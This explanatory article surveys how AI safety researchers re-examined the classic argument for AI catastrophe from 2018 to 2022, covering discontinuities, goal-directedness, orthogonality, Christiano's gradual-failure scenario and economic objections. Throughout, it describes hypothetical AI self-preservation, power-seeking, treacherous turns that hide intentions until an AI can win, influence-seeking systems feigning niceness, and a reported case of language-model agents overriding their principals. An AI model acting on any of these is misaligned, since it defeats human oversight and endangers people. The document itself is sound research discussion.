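# How AI safety researchers re-examined the basic case for AI catastrophe, premise by premise, 2018 to 2022

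## What was the basic case for AI catastrophe, and who re-examined it?

The basic case for AI catastrophe is the argument that AI systems more capable than people will pursue goals, that those goals will be bad for people, and that such systems will be able to take control of the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, developed it in essays from the 2000s onward. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, discussed it at greatest length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The argument drew money and people into AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, and into AI governance, which deals with the rules and institutions around it. Between 2018 and 2022, several people in those fields re-examined its steps.

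The worry is older than the essays. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from a 1965 proposal by the mathematician I. J. Good. He proposed that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, would then spot further improvements, and would soon leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". According to the Oxford Martin School's summary of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom's guiding comparison is with gorillas. Other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws, but people dominate the planet because they have cleverer brains, and the fate of the gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. A machine that surpassed human brains might put people in the gorillas' position.

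### The argument in seven steps

Writers cut the argument up differently. At full length it runs:

1. People build superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms them at nearly all the mental work that matters.
2. It arrives by a sudden jump in capability.
3. It is one goal-directed agent: a single system whose behaviour makes most sense as an attempt to bring about some outcome.
4. Its goals are wrong, in that they differ from what people intended or would accept.
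5. Wrong goals lead it to seek power.
6. It is strong enough to win against everyone who tries to stop it.
7. The outcome is catastrophic: human extinction, or a permanent loss of control over the future.

Yudkowsky's own short version has four parts: intelligence can serve any goal; very different goals call for the same dangerous means; AI may gain capability very rapidly or end up far ahead; and so unfriendly AI is a critical problem that somebody has to solve. He challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which of these he denied, and Caplan (2016) published the list with his replies. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, used three premises in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022): superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed; the outcomes they aim at will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe; and such systems will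 be capable of taking control. Yudkowsky made rapid gain in capability a separate premise and spent little effort on whether the AI would be an agent at all. Grace put that question first and treated rapid takeover as one of two ways AI could take control, the other being a gradual build-up of resources.

The standard illustration is a story about a paperclip factory. In his 2018 conference talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Ben Garfinkel told it roughly as follows. A factory owner finds a superintelligent AI on the doorstep, writes "maximize paperclip production" on a note, and puts the note in the AI's slot for a goal. The AI works out that the best way to do this is to take over all the world's resources and turn them into paperclips, and it is too capable for anyone to stop. The story fits the whole chain of argument into a few lines, and most of the technical vocabulary names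 something that happens in it, though nobody offers the story as a forecast.

### The terms of art

Critics call a sudden jump a discontinuity, meaning a rise in capability far larger than earlier progress would suggest. Steady progress can be illustrated with a made-up scale from the *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), on which rats score 10, average humans 100 and Einstein 200. If machines gained two points a year, they would take forty-five years to climb from rat to average human and another fifty to reach Einstein, and everybody would see them coming. The classic scenario has two jumps, which Garfinkel distinguished in the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). In the first, a world of narrow and fairly inconsequential AI programs gains, within perhaps a day or a month, a single system with the all-round abilities of a person.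 In the second, that system rapidly surpasses human level, because its owners run it on far more computing power or because it improves its own code.

Grace complains that the term "goal-directed" is vague. Its strictest reading is the utility maximiser, an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected value on one fixed scale. The owner's paperclip machine is a utility maximiser that ranks every possible future only by the number of paperclips in it.

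Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A very intelligent machine could therefore devote itself to making paperclips without seeing the goal as silly. By intelligence Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A mind could have that skill and use it to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the decimals of pi. Bostrom allowed for minor exceptions, such as a very dim system that could not hold very complicated goals in memory. He also argued that the thesis survives even if there are objective moral facts, since a system might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

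The thesis is only about which goals an AI could have. It doesn't establish which goals an AI will have or, as Bostrom noted separately, how hard it would be to give a machine a chosen goal. Concluding that an AI will have the wrong goals therefore requires further premises. Bostrom added that simple goals, such as calculating digits of pi, are probably easier to build in than human values. Grace's reconstruction adds that we have no usable way to direct a machine toward human goals, and that machine learning may produce a system with goals other than the ones its training rewarded.

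The instrumental convergence thesis takes the argument from wrong goals to power. It is the claim that very different final goals give an agent reasons to seek the same means. Bostrom listed five of them:

- Self-preservation, because an agent that still exists tomorrow can work on its goal tomorrow.
- Keeping its present goals, because an agent whose goals change will stop working for the old ones.
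- Cognitive enhancement, because better thinking makes for better decisions.
- Better technology, because it yields more output from the same inputs.
- Resources, because matter and energy serve nearly any project.

Even an agent with a modest goal may keep acquiring resources. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could make them and then acquire more resources to keep checking that there were 32, as long as checking didn't require giving up anything it valued more. It could treat people as raw material, and also as a threat, since they might switch it off. In Bostrom's account, however, the agent that seeks unlimited resources has no serious rivals. He wrote that competition among several comparable agents complicates the reasoning in ways not yet fully understood. His case for power-seeking is therefore strongest when the single agent of step 3 and the winning strength of step 6 are already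 in place.

Bostrom argues that the makers of such a system could miss the danger during testing because of a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win. A passage from *Superintelligence*, which appeared separately as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* (2014), gives the example of an AI with the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being useful, so it answers questions, earns money and has a delightful personality. Each improvement makes it more pleasing, and its makers conclude that smarter means safer. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work more reliably. If it cannot yet get away with this, it may hide the idea until it can. Its goal has not changed, so its makers could learn very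 little from its earlier good behaviour.

The AI is waiting for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to take control of the world against all others. When Grace ran an online reading group on Bostrom's book, the discussion under Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, turned to historical cases. One reader proposed Cortés and Pizarro, who overthrew empires of millions with a few hundred men each; others objected that much of their success was due to smallpox and local allies. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times more productive, it would still have only a modest fraction of the world's output. Christiano therefore thought that a decisive advantage also depended on a rapid and unexpected jump. The jump mattered so much to the classic argument because it would produce a single agent strong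 enough to take control, and would remove the years in which people might have learned from smaller failures.

### Critics from inside the field

Many people had rejected this argument before 2018, but mostly briefly and from outside the field. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that a large fraction of the machine learning researchers who meet the argument "bounce off" it. They notice that no one can describe the disaster in realistic detail, as one can with a pandemic, and they find words like "goals" and "intelligence" fuzzy. They also see little of their own work in the argument. Bostrom's chapter on giving an AI values, as Garfinkel remembered it, has about two paragraphs on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward. And they expect engineers to fix safety problems, as the psychologist Steven Pinker did when he pointed out that there are strong incentives for bridges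 not to fall down. Garfinkel considers most of this a reasonable basis for initial scepticism. But none of it identifies a false step in the argument, so readers Bostrom had persuaded, including Garfinkel, found it easy to set aside.

Caplan's reply is a short blog post, but he at least went through the premises in order. He agreed with instrumental convergence in one word and rejected rapid capability gain "at least in spirit". His best point was that nobody is "automatically nice", humanity included, so for the conclusion to follow, Yudkowsky needed the stronger premise that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice.

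The critics of 2018 to 2022 worked on AI safety or governance themselves and thought the work worth doing. Garfinkel was a researcher at Bostrom's institute and had first become interested in the subject through *Superintelligence*. He supported the growth of AI safety as a field, and in his 2018 talk he ranked safety and governance work "head and shoulders" above most other ways to help the long-term future, partly because fewer than a hundred people were doing it. Grace calls her objections "gaps" and says that some of them can probably be filled, though she does not know how.

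Insiders had read the sources, so nobody could dismiss them for missing the point, and they were arguing against their own profession's interest when they doubted a premise. But people who think the whole argument is worthless seldom take jobs in AI safety, so these critics' continued support for the field is only weak evidence that it deserved support. Their objections to particular steps carry more weight than their general endorsement.

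### Garfinkel's complaint

Garfinkel gave his talk to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. AI had become prominent in the movement: about 5% of the grants from the Open Philanthropy Project, the leading grant-maker in the area, went to AI risk, and people were changing careers over it. Garfinkel wanted to know what justified this, and he found the published arguments thin. The case for civilisation-scale accidents consisted of *Superintelligence*, Yudkowsky's essays, and a handful of shorter pieces that made much the same points. Most of it predated the rise of deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, which had since come to dominate AI research. It also predated *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which Dario Amodei and colleagues described safety problems in terms that working AI researchers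 recognised.

He also complained that hardly anyone had checked the arguments. Many people had expressed doubts, but very few sceptical experts had gone through the arguments point by point and written down where they thought the mistakes were. He did not expect this to correct itself, because sceptical AI researchers would not take the time and sceptics without the expertise were afraid of sounding ignorant. Events would not settle the matter soon either, since the long-run future gives no early feedback. He also thought the community might be biased towards AI because it was fun to talk about.

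Garfinkel said that he was not a technical researcher and that many people in the field had arguments they had never published. His verdict that the case was "not decisive" covered only what was in print. The sudden jump had fared better in print than the other steps. The economist Robin Hanson had argued with Yudkowsky about it at book length in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, and Garfinkel sent his listeners to Grace and Christiano for more on jumps. The complaint is fairest for the steps about agency, goals and power. When a doctoral student in machine learning asked how to help, Garfinkel suggested simple blog posts, because there was almost nothing online that he could give to someone who wanted the sceptical case.

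Over the next four years that changed. The main works, with the step each one tested, are these:

- 2018: Garfinkel, in the London talk, questioned the sudden jump (step 2) and the difficulty of giving a machine acceptable goals (step 4).
- 2018: Rohin Shah, in essays on goal-directed behaviour for the online *Value Learning* sequence, asked whether superhuman intelligence has to be goal-directed (step 3).
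- 2019: Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence*, asked whether advanced AI would take the form of one general agent (also step 3).
- 2019: Richard Ngo, in *Disentangling Arguments for the Importance of AI Safety*, tested no single step but sorted the different arguments that people were running together.
- 2019: Tom Adamczewski, in *A Shift in Arguments for AI Risk*, examined how far the case still depended on a discontinuity (step 2).
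- 2020: Garfinkel, in the interview with Lempel and colleagues, returned to the jump and added objections to the use of the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses (steps 2, 4 and 5).
- 2020: Ngo, in *AGI Safety from First Principles*, rebuilt the chain for systems that people train and do not program by hand.
- 2021: Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, restated the chain as explicit premises and put a probability on each.
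- 2022: Grace listed gaps in the arguments for goal-directedness, for bad goals and for the power to take control (steps 3, 4 and 6).

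## Had the arguments changed by 2019?

By 2019 many people working on AI safety no longer justified it with the arguments Bostrom had made in 2014. Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) examined the change in most detail. He wrote it in February, while working at Bostrom's institute, and published it in May with flaws he knew about because he was about to start a new job. He credited Garfinkel with many of the ideas, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their conclusions independently.

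Adamczewski found three features in *Superintelligence*. The danger comes from the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI to pursue goals its makers would accept. Superintelligent AI is likely to arrive through a discontinuity. And an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, is likely to follow. He argued that Bostrom needed the discontinuity to reach that last claim, because three steps on the way depend on it:

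- One AI gains a decisive strategic advantage. Gradual progress would leave its rivals close behind.
- People cannot solve the alignment problem by trial and error. With gradual progress, AI would stay at each level of capability long enough for people to use it, see small accidents and correct the fault.
- The AI makes a treacherous turn. Without a jump, people would presumably first meet weaker systems that tried to deceive them and failed.

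Adamczewski thought a moderate jump might lead to accidents that killed thousands of people, but that only a very strong one would create a single moment at which an AI could cause an existential catastrophe. One reader agreed that slower was safer but asked how slow progress would have to be. The reader thought two hundred years would be enough, but that over a few decades the accidents might simply get worse while governments argued about them, with some banning the research and others speeding it up. Adamczewski's point about trial and error therefore depends on people having time and being able to fix the problems they see.

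### Arguments that do without a jump

Christiano and Grace had dropped the discontinuity from the argument but kept the alignment problem. In their account, what matters is the gap between AIs and people, not whether one AI is far ahead of the others. If companies and governments hand most decisions to AIs whose values differ from ours, human values gradually stop shaping the future. Adamczewski noted that Christiano and Grace seemed undecided whether to call this an existential risk.

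Other people had fears unrelated to alignment: that someone would misuse AI, that it would make war between great powers more likely, or that competition would erode human values by favouring the countries, companies or AIs most willing to abandon them. These arguments don't need a jump either. But Adamczewski thought the harms would rarely be existential in scale, and hardly anyone had worked the arguments out in detail. Garfinkel similarly argued in his 2018 talk that nobody had done enough research to know whether AI would make war more likely, and that even a mid-sized war might have little effect on the distant future.

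The field's one detailed argument relied on a jump, and the arguments that didn't were scattered over a few blog posts. Adamczewski asked people to say which argument persuaded them, since the answer affects which safety work is worth doing and how much funding it deserves. He described three attitudes. Some people think a jump is probable, some have reasons for concern that don't involve one, and some focus on a jump because they see no other way to affect the long-term future. A reader suggested a fourth, which may well have been common: a jump is unlikely, perhaps much less than 50% likely, but likely enough to prepare for. People who hold this view can keep most of Bostrom's argument but not his conclusion that catastrophe is likely.

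Rohin Shah, who reviewed the piece for his newsletter on alignment research, was glad to see it but did not accept that people would fix misalignment early. He thought early misalignment might be obvious but still hard to fix, and that people might keep using the system because it was "aligned enough" to be useful at that level. He still expected humanity to cope, mostly because of a general faith in people's ability to deal with problems, but said that nobody had a good concrete account of why the failure would not happen. He was motivated most by a much simpler argument, that AI will have a very large impact and it is worth some effort to make that impact good.

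### Ngo's six arguments

Richard Ngo had noticed the same variety in January 2019, at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the all-round abilities of a person. He had taken the different reasons people gave for caring about AI safety to be versions of one idea. After the conference, Ngo (2019), in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, listed at least six, and called them distinct because a person could accept any one and reject the rest:

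1. *Maximisers are dangerous.* A superintelligent AI will behave as a utility maximiser, and nobody can write down a function for it that captures human values. This is the classic argument, sudden jump included, and Ngo identified it as the founding thesis of Yudkowsky and Bostrom.
2. *Target loading.* Even if we knew exactly what we wanted an AI to do, we would not know how to build one that tried to do it.
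3. *Prosaic alignment.* Developers reach human-level AI without any new insight into intelligence. AIs come to dominate the economy, competitors overtake anyone who slows down to align them, and most resources end up under the control of AIs that don't prioritise human values.
4. *Human safety.* No person or known institution would use absolute power well for thousands or millions of years, so an AI that faithfully carries out a good person's values is not enough.
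5. *Misuse and vulnerabilities.* AI that does what it is told could still help people invent terrible weapons, set up a stable totalitarian state, or run a vast engineering project with a fatal bug in it.
6. *Large impacts.* AI will change the world so much that it is worth finding out how to steer the change. In a stronger version, people become the second most intelligent species on the planet and lose control of their future unless they find a reliable way to keep it.

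Ngo later reduced his six arguments to three. He added a note that the arguments about maximisers, target loading and prosaic alignment, along with the strong version of large impacts, were facets of one core argument, which he called the "second species" argument. He had also stopped thinking of human safety as an AI safety problem. The core argument, misuse, and the weak version of large impacts remained, but Garfinkel had already identified a gap in the last of these. A change can be enormous without giving anyone leverage over it. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted the industrial revolution to go well could hardly have done anything with a foreseeable effect on the world today. Ngo guessed that AI would be easier to influence, because it would develop faster and fewer people would hold power during its development.

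### From written goals to learned behaviour

A second change concerned how AI systems get their goals. In the paperclip story, the machine is already brilliant when its owner gives it a goal. Garfinkel pointed out that machine learning works roughly the other way round. Researchers start with a goal or a source of feedback, and the system becomes more capable while that feedback directs its behaviour. He also questioned the story's usual moral, that human preferences are too subtle to state precisely. Researchers have trained machines to recognise faces and fly helicopters, though nobody can state precisely how to do those things either.

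Ngo's target loading argument avoids this objection because it places the difficulty in training. Researchers can give a neural network only a finite number of examples and rewards, and the network may extend them to new situations in ways no person would. He compares this to evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes but produced people who want many other things. The argument splits the old worry about wrong goals into two problems, choosing what to reward and making sure that the trained system ends up pursuing it. Researchers call a failure at the second inner misalignment. The change also made the premise easier to test, because researchers can run experiments on what a network learns from its rewards, while whether human values fit in a formula is largely a question for philosophers.

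### Christiano's gradual catastrophe

The main scenario in Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) was an alignment failure without a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Christiano thought catastrophe would probably not take the stereotyped form of a sudden takeover by one malicious AI. He expected something closer to that if progress were fast enough, but he was scared even if people had several years.

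The first part of the story is about goals that are easy to measure. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and see which ones work. There is no such test for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Machine learning is very good at trial and error, so it widens the gap between what people can measure and what they care about. Police forces end up reducing complaints by suppressing them and hiding their own failures, and companies make profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. For a while people notice and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for people to reason about unaided, and the search for better measures is itself handed to machines with a measurable target. Everyone might never agree at any one time that something has gone wrong. People do get richer for a time,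 and a country that slows down falls behind.

The second part is about systems that seek influence. Training searches through a huge number of possible behaviours and keeps those that score well. An influence-seeking system would score well, because pleasing its trainers is a good way to gain influence. Christiano did not know how often this would happen. One reason for worry is that many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. On the other hand, training changes a system gradually, so it might settle into roughly the right behaviour before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He found it very plausible that influence-seekers would appear by default. Once they had, favouring systems that seemed nice would only train them to keep up that appearance.

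Some of these systems fail visibly, as when an automated company takes the money and runs. If people are good at catching small failures, they may never get a medium-sized warning shot. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off a cascade of failures from which people cannot recover, and the influence-seekers no longer have any reason to behave well. This is a treacherous turn by many systems at once, and none of them needs a decisive strategic advantage of its own. The scenario answers Adamczewski's point about trial and error, because people get years of practice on small failures and still don't prevent the catastrophe. It doesn't show that this is likely, and Christiano wrote that any precise vision of catastrophe would be highly unlikely.

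### The objection from economics

Robin Hanson, who had earlier told Yudkowsky that a sudden takeover did not fit what economists know about growth, now told Christiano that a gradual takeover did not fit what they know about agents. Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, interpreted Christiano's scenario as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal hires an agent to do a job but cannot see everything the agent knows and does. The agent can use this to earn more than it otherwise would, and economists call the extra earnings an agency rent.

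Hanson thought it plausible that rents and losses grow roughly in proportion to the work, so if agents do twice as much for us, we lose about twice as much through them and are still ahead. Christiano's argument seemed to need losses that grow fast enough to ruin us, and Hanson knew of nothing in the literature to support this. Economists have found many things that make agents harder to manage, such as hidden actions and noisy information about results, but not that smarter agents are worse, other things being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still produce modest rents. Hanson imagined a twelve-year-old monarch choosing people to run the kingdom, and suspected that the child would do better with more capable candidates. Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, took up the example and objected that economists' models assume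 someone can enforce the contract, which human institutions might not be able to do against advanced AI.

Carlier and Davidson reviewed the economics for *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) and asked Christiano what he had meant. He said that ordinary rents would be enough to enrich AI systems as a group, and that people, until then the only superpower, would have a rival. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it ends in conflict. People would lose their share of influence over the future, and might also lose a war. Economists' models cover how an agent gets its rents but not what it does with them, so Carlier and Davidson concluded that the literature neither contradicts the story nor gives it much support. They also thought Hanson's reading had been reasonable, given how Christiano had written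 the original. Garfinkel had apparently read it the same way. He told them that since the industrial revolution societies had pursued more proxy measures, and pursued them harder, while life kept getting better.

In Bostrom's scenario, by contrast, the AI does the damage while carrying out its task, and the rents would be enormous. Carlier and Davidson found little about this in the literature either. Nearly all the models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, whereas in Bostrom's scenario the owner has overlooked the catastrophic one. The economist Daniel Garrett told them it was easy to write a model in which a principal unknowingly rewards an agent for killing everyone, and that this might be why economists paid such cases little attention. Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They did not describe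 how they had searched, as one reader complained, so it is hard to judge whether they missed relevant work.

Carlier and Davidson's review did not persuade Hanson. He wrote in the comments that he had only put the burden of argument on those who think AI is a special case, and that anyone can complain about the assumptions of any theory. He added that real employers are often unaware of what their employees might do, and that economists would have had good reason to model this if it explained many real failures. The reply was that a sudden and massive gap in intelligence would make the unawareness far greater than in ordinary cases. It came with the concession that so large a departure from past experience counts against Bostrom's scenario.

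Christiano's scenario depends heavily on whether AIs would earn rents at all. Christiano and Hanson agreed that without rents, the wealth AIs create would go to their owners. Wei Dai pointed out that competing agents might bid against one another until no rent was left, and Carlier and Davidson changed a claim that agents "will" get rents to say that AI agents "could" get them. AIs are easy to copy, so competition between them might be fierce, which would push rents down. But their work might also become too complex for anyone to monitor, which would push rents up. Carlier and Davidson found no economist who had modelled the two effects together for AI.

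Researchers have since applied the framework to real systems. Phelps and Ranson (2023) reported, in a comment on Hanson's post, that agents built on the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principals' objectives in a simple online shopping task. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses the economics and law of agency to analyse AI agents that carry out online tasks with little supervision. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists already had definitions for some of the behaviour that AI researchers call scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals. This work supports Hanson's view that the literature is relevant to AI, but his objection was about the size of the losses, which a shopping task does not settle.

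### Was it motivated reasoning?

Garfinkel had warned in 2018 about what he called "justification drift". If a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons keep changing, he said, it should treat this like a check engine light on a car, because people may be looking for arguments to support what they already want to believe. Ngo gave the same warning, but also offered a counterargument that he credited to the researcher Beth Barnes. Before anyone had built nuclear weapons, different people might have feared deliberate use, an accident, a runaway chain reaction or political instability. Some of those fears would have been mistaken, but the overall concern was still sound. This comparison applies better to reasons held at the same time than to reasons that replace one another.

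Wei Dai thought the charge was unfair to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and argued in the comments on Ngo's post that many of the supposedly new arguments were old ones that nobody had written up clearly. Yudkowsky had proposed that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, which already took the unreliability of human values into account. Early writers had also wanted a single agent in control of the world partly because they feared that competition among many AIs would end badly. Readers of Adamczewski similarly argued that the early worry about whether an AI would keep its values while rewriting its own code had nothing to do with sudden growth. They added that some people in 2010 surely feared misuse most, and that the field had grown to include them by 2019.

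Ngo apologised and said he had meant the field as a whole, which he knew only as a newcomer. He thought researchers had become more concerned about target loading and prosaic alignment, less focused on AI that improves itself, and more critical of the claim that a rational AI must be a utility maximiser. More of them also expected slow progress. He offered three explanations, which could all be partly true:

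- The original proponents had not changed their minds, but their arguments had attracted newcomers who disagreed with them and found other reasons to stay.
- Some of the original proponents had changed their minds.
- People had misread the proponents, or the proponents had stressed some of their beliefs at the expense of others, so that only the emphasis had changed.

Ngo counted newcomers' disagreements and proponents' changes of mind as weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. Wei Dai replied that some of both would happen in any field, including an important one. Ngo answered that he had found more than he expected, and that his opinion of the original arguments had fallen from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good". That correction seems about the right size. Deep learning had changed AI researchers' daily work between 2014 and 2019, and unchanged arguments would have been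 more suspicious.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, answered Adamczewski, Garfinkel and Ngo in a footnote. He saw some drift in places, but for him and various others he knew, the basic thrust had been "pretty constant": advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if their objectives were bad they might have reason to disempower humans. He had never regarded a sudden jump as essential. A later list, AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, partly supports his view. Its first argument is about AI agents that have bad goals and are competent enough to gain power, and it doesn't require a jump.

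However, Carlsmith also listed how his version differed from earlier ones. He put less weight than some on very rapid progress, on AI that improves itself, and on one actor dominating the world, and he did not rely on utility maximisers. These are much the same premises that Adamczewski and Ngo had seen people abandon. The thrust of the argument stayed constant partly because Carlsmith stated it so generally. He has a good answer to the suspicion that people had swapped one argument for an unrelated one, but Adamczewski's narrower point still stands. Bostrom had used the jump to argue that catastrophe was likely and not just possible, so anyone who gives up the jump needs some other way to say how likely catastrophe is.

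## Does the danger depend on a sudden jump in capability?

Garfinkel was more interested in the first of the two jumps in the classic scenario, from narrow programs to a machine with a person's all-round abilities. He called it "brain in a box", a phrase he took from Yudkowsky. Writers on AI risk had argued at length about what such a machine would do next, but few had argued that it would arrive so suddenly. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that he couldn't remember anything in *Superintelligence* that weighed this scenario against a more gradual one. Elsewhere he had found only fragments of that comparison, such as in parts of the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky.

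Garfinkel's alternative was "smooth expansion", in which AI systems can do more tasks each year than they could the year before. Individual systems also become more general, plan over longer periods and work more independently. Eventually one system can do everything a person can, but by then it is far better than people at most tasks, and many other systems are superhuman in their own areas. Garfinkel wasn't committed to this scenario. He thought the most likely future was a gradual one too strange to describe, and he put the chance of a really large jump below 10%, a number he called somewhat made up.

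Smooth progress can still be fast. Garfinkel gave at least a one in three chance that economic and technological change would eventually become radically faster, because research would no longer be limited by the number of human researchers. If that happened, he thought there was less than a 5% chance that the transition would take two years or less. But he also said that if human labour became irrelevant within ten years, something "pretty jumpy" must have happened. His confidence in smooth progress therefore depended partly on his belief that human labour would not become irrelevant for a long time.

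### What would a slow takeoff look like?

Researchers use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. In AI Impacts' summary of Bostrom's terms, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) instead calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% today, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be far faster than normal growth and might count as moderate on Bostrom's scale.

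Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse. That earlier AI would affect economic growth and military power almost as much. The most capable systems would therefore arrive in a world that AI had already transformed, and their builders would have strong competitors.

Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay passage by passage in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He granted that a slightly worse AI would come first, but not that it would matter much. His examples were the first nuclear pile, which was almost critical an hour before it went critical, and the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes, which were not just slightly slower aeroplanes. He expected world output to keep growing at about 5% a year until everybody suddenly died. He thought this partly because regulation and bureaucracy would keep weaker AI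 from transforming the economy. For example, an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time, because the delay comes from other steps. This is a good objection to Christiano's test as well as to his forecast. AI could improve smoothly for years without world output doubling in any four-year period, and under the test that would count as a fast takeoff.

Christiano and Yudkowsky both thought the comparison between people and chimpanzees mattered a great deal. Chimpanzees have most of the biological equipment that people have, but far less than a tenth of the impact. Christiano argued that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers will try to make their systems useful at every stage. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. He said human evolution had shown that a small change to a chimpanzee-like design can open up a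 huge range of abilities at once, and that developers might find a similar change before weaker AI had spread through the economy.

Garfinkel said that a careful version of this comparison would most raise his estimate of the chance of a jump, but he knew of none longer than about a page. Grace doubted that the comparison applies to AI, because small changes in brains may not generally produce large changes in ability, and people may differ from other apes partly because they communicate better. The comparison shows that a jump is possible, but it is a single case, and nobody has worked out how closely AI development resembles it. Christiano himself later put the chance of a fast takeoff, as he defined it, at about 30%.

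### How often does technology jump?

AI Impacts looked for jumps in the history of other technologies. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measured each jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A machine that now reaches 800 has delivered a hundred years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. The researchers called a jump large if it was at least a hundred years ahead of the trend, and robust if it clearly broke with a well-formed trend.

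They examined 38 trends in 21 areas. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and fifteen had a large one. Altogether there were 88 jumps, 39 of them large, and 63 separate events had produced them. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, described all ten:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
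- the first working transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second one, eight years later
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, which shelled Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the intercontinental ballistic missile
- a ceramic superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones

Nuclear weapons were the most dramatic jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as effective as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as effective. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as effective as TNT.

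Of the trends, 32% had a large, robust jump, but the researchers had picked trends that looked likely to have one, so the figure for technology in general is probably lower. Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". Neither of the two AI trends, in chess and in image recognition, had a jump of even ten years. AI Impacts wrote in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that it had seen no convincing argument that AI was more likely to jump than other technologies, though it considered the question open.

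Some of the details support Christiano's view. Features of products, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. Jumps were also more common in features incidental to an activity than in measures of how well it was going. This is roughly what one would expect if people make steady progress on what they are trying hardest to improve, although Grace left that question for later work.

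The first nonstop transatlantic flight supports Yudkowsky's view. Aeroplanes had gradually gained speed and range for sixteen years, but they couldn't compete with ships for the Atlantic record until one could fly the whole way. The first to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner, so steady progress in aircraft had produced a sudden jump in the speed of Atlantic crossings. But people following the trends could have predicted some jumps of this kind. Grace thought this was true of the ballistic missile, because a rocket has to reach a certain speed to cross an ocean at all.

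### Does AI that improves AI make progress explosive?

A jump could also come from a feedback loop in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Grace pointed out that such a loop need not be fast. Technology has long helped people improve technology, so an argument for sudden catastrophe needs evidence about the loop's speed. Garfinkel gave a reason to expect a gradual start. Making better computer chips, for instance, involves many different tasks, from designing circuits to building factories, and AI would probably take them over one by one, rather than automating science in a single year.

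Gradual automation could still leave people little time. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson estimated how long it would take to go from AI that could do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to AI that could do all of them. Assuming human-level AI arrives this century, he gave about a 10% chance of less than three months, 25% of less than a year, and 50% of less than three years. He expected AI to automate AI research early, so the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research would already be well under way by the time AI could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks.

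The loop looked slower when Davidson estimated its speed directly. He gave about a 30% chance that AI would go from being able to do 20% of AI research to being able to do all of it in less than three years, and about a 70% chance that this would take less than ten.

### What does gradual progress buy?

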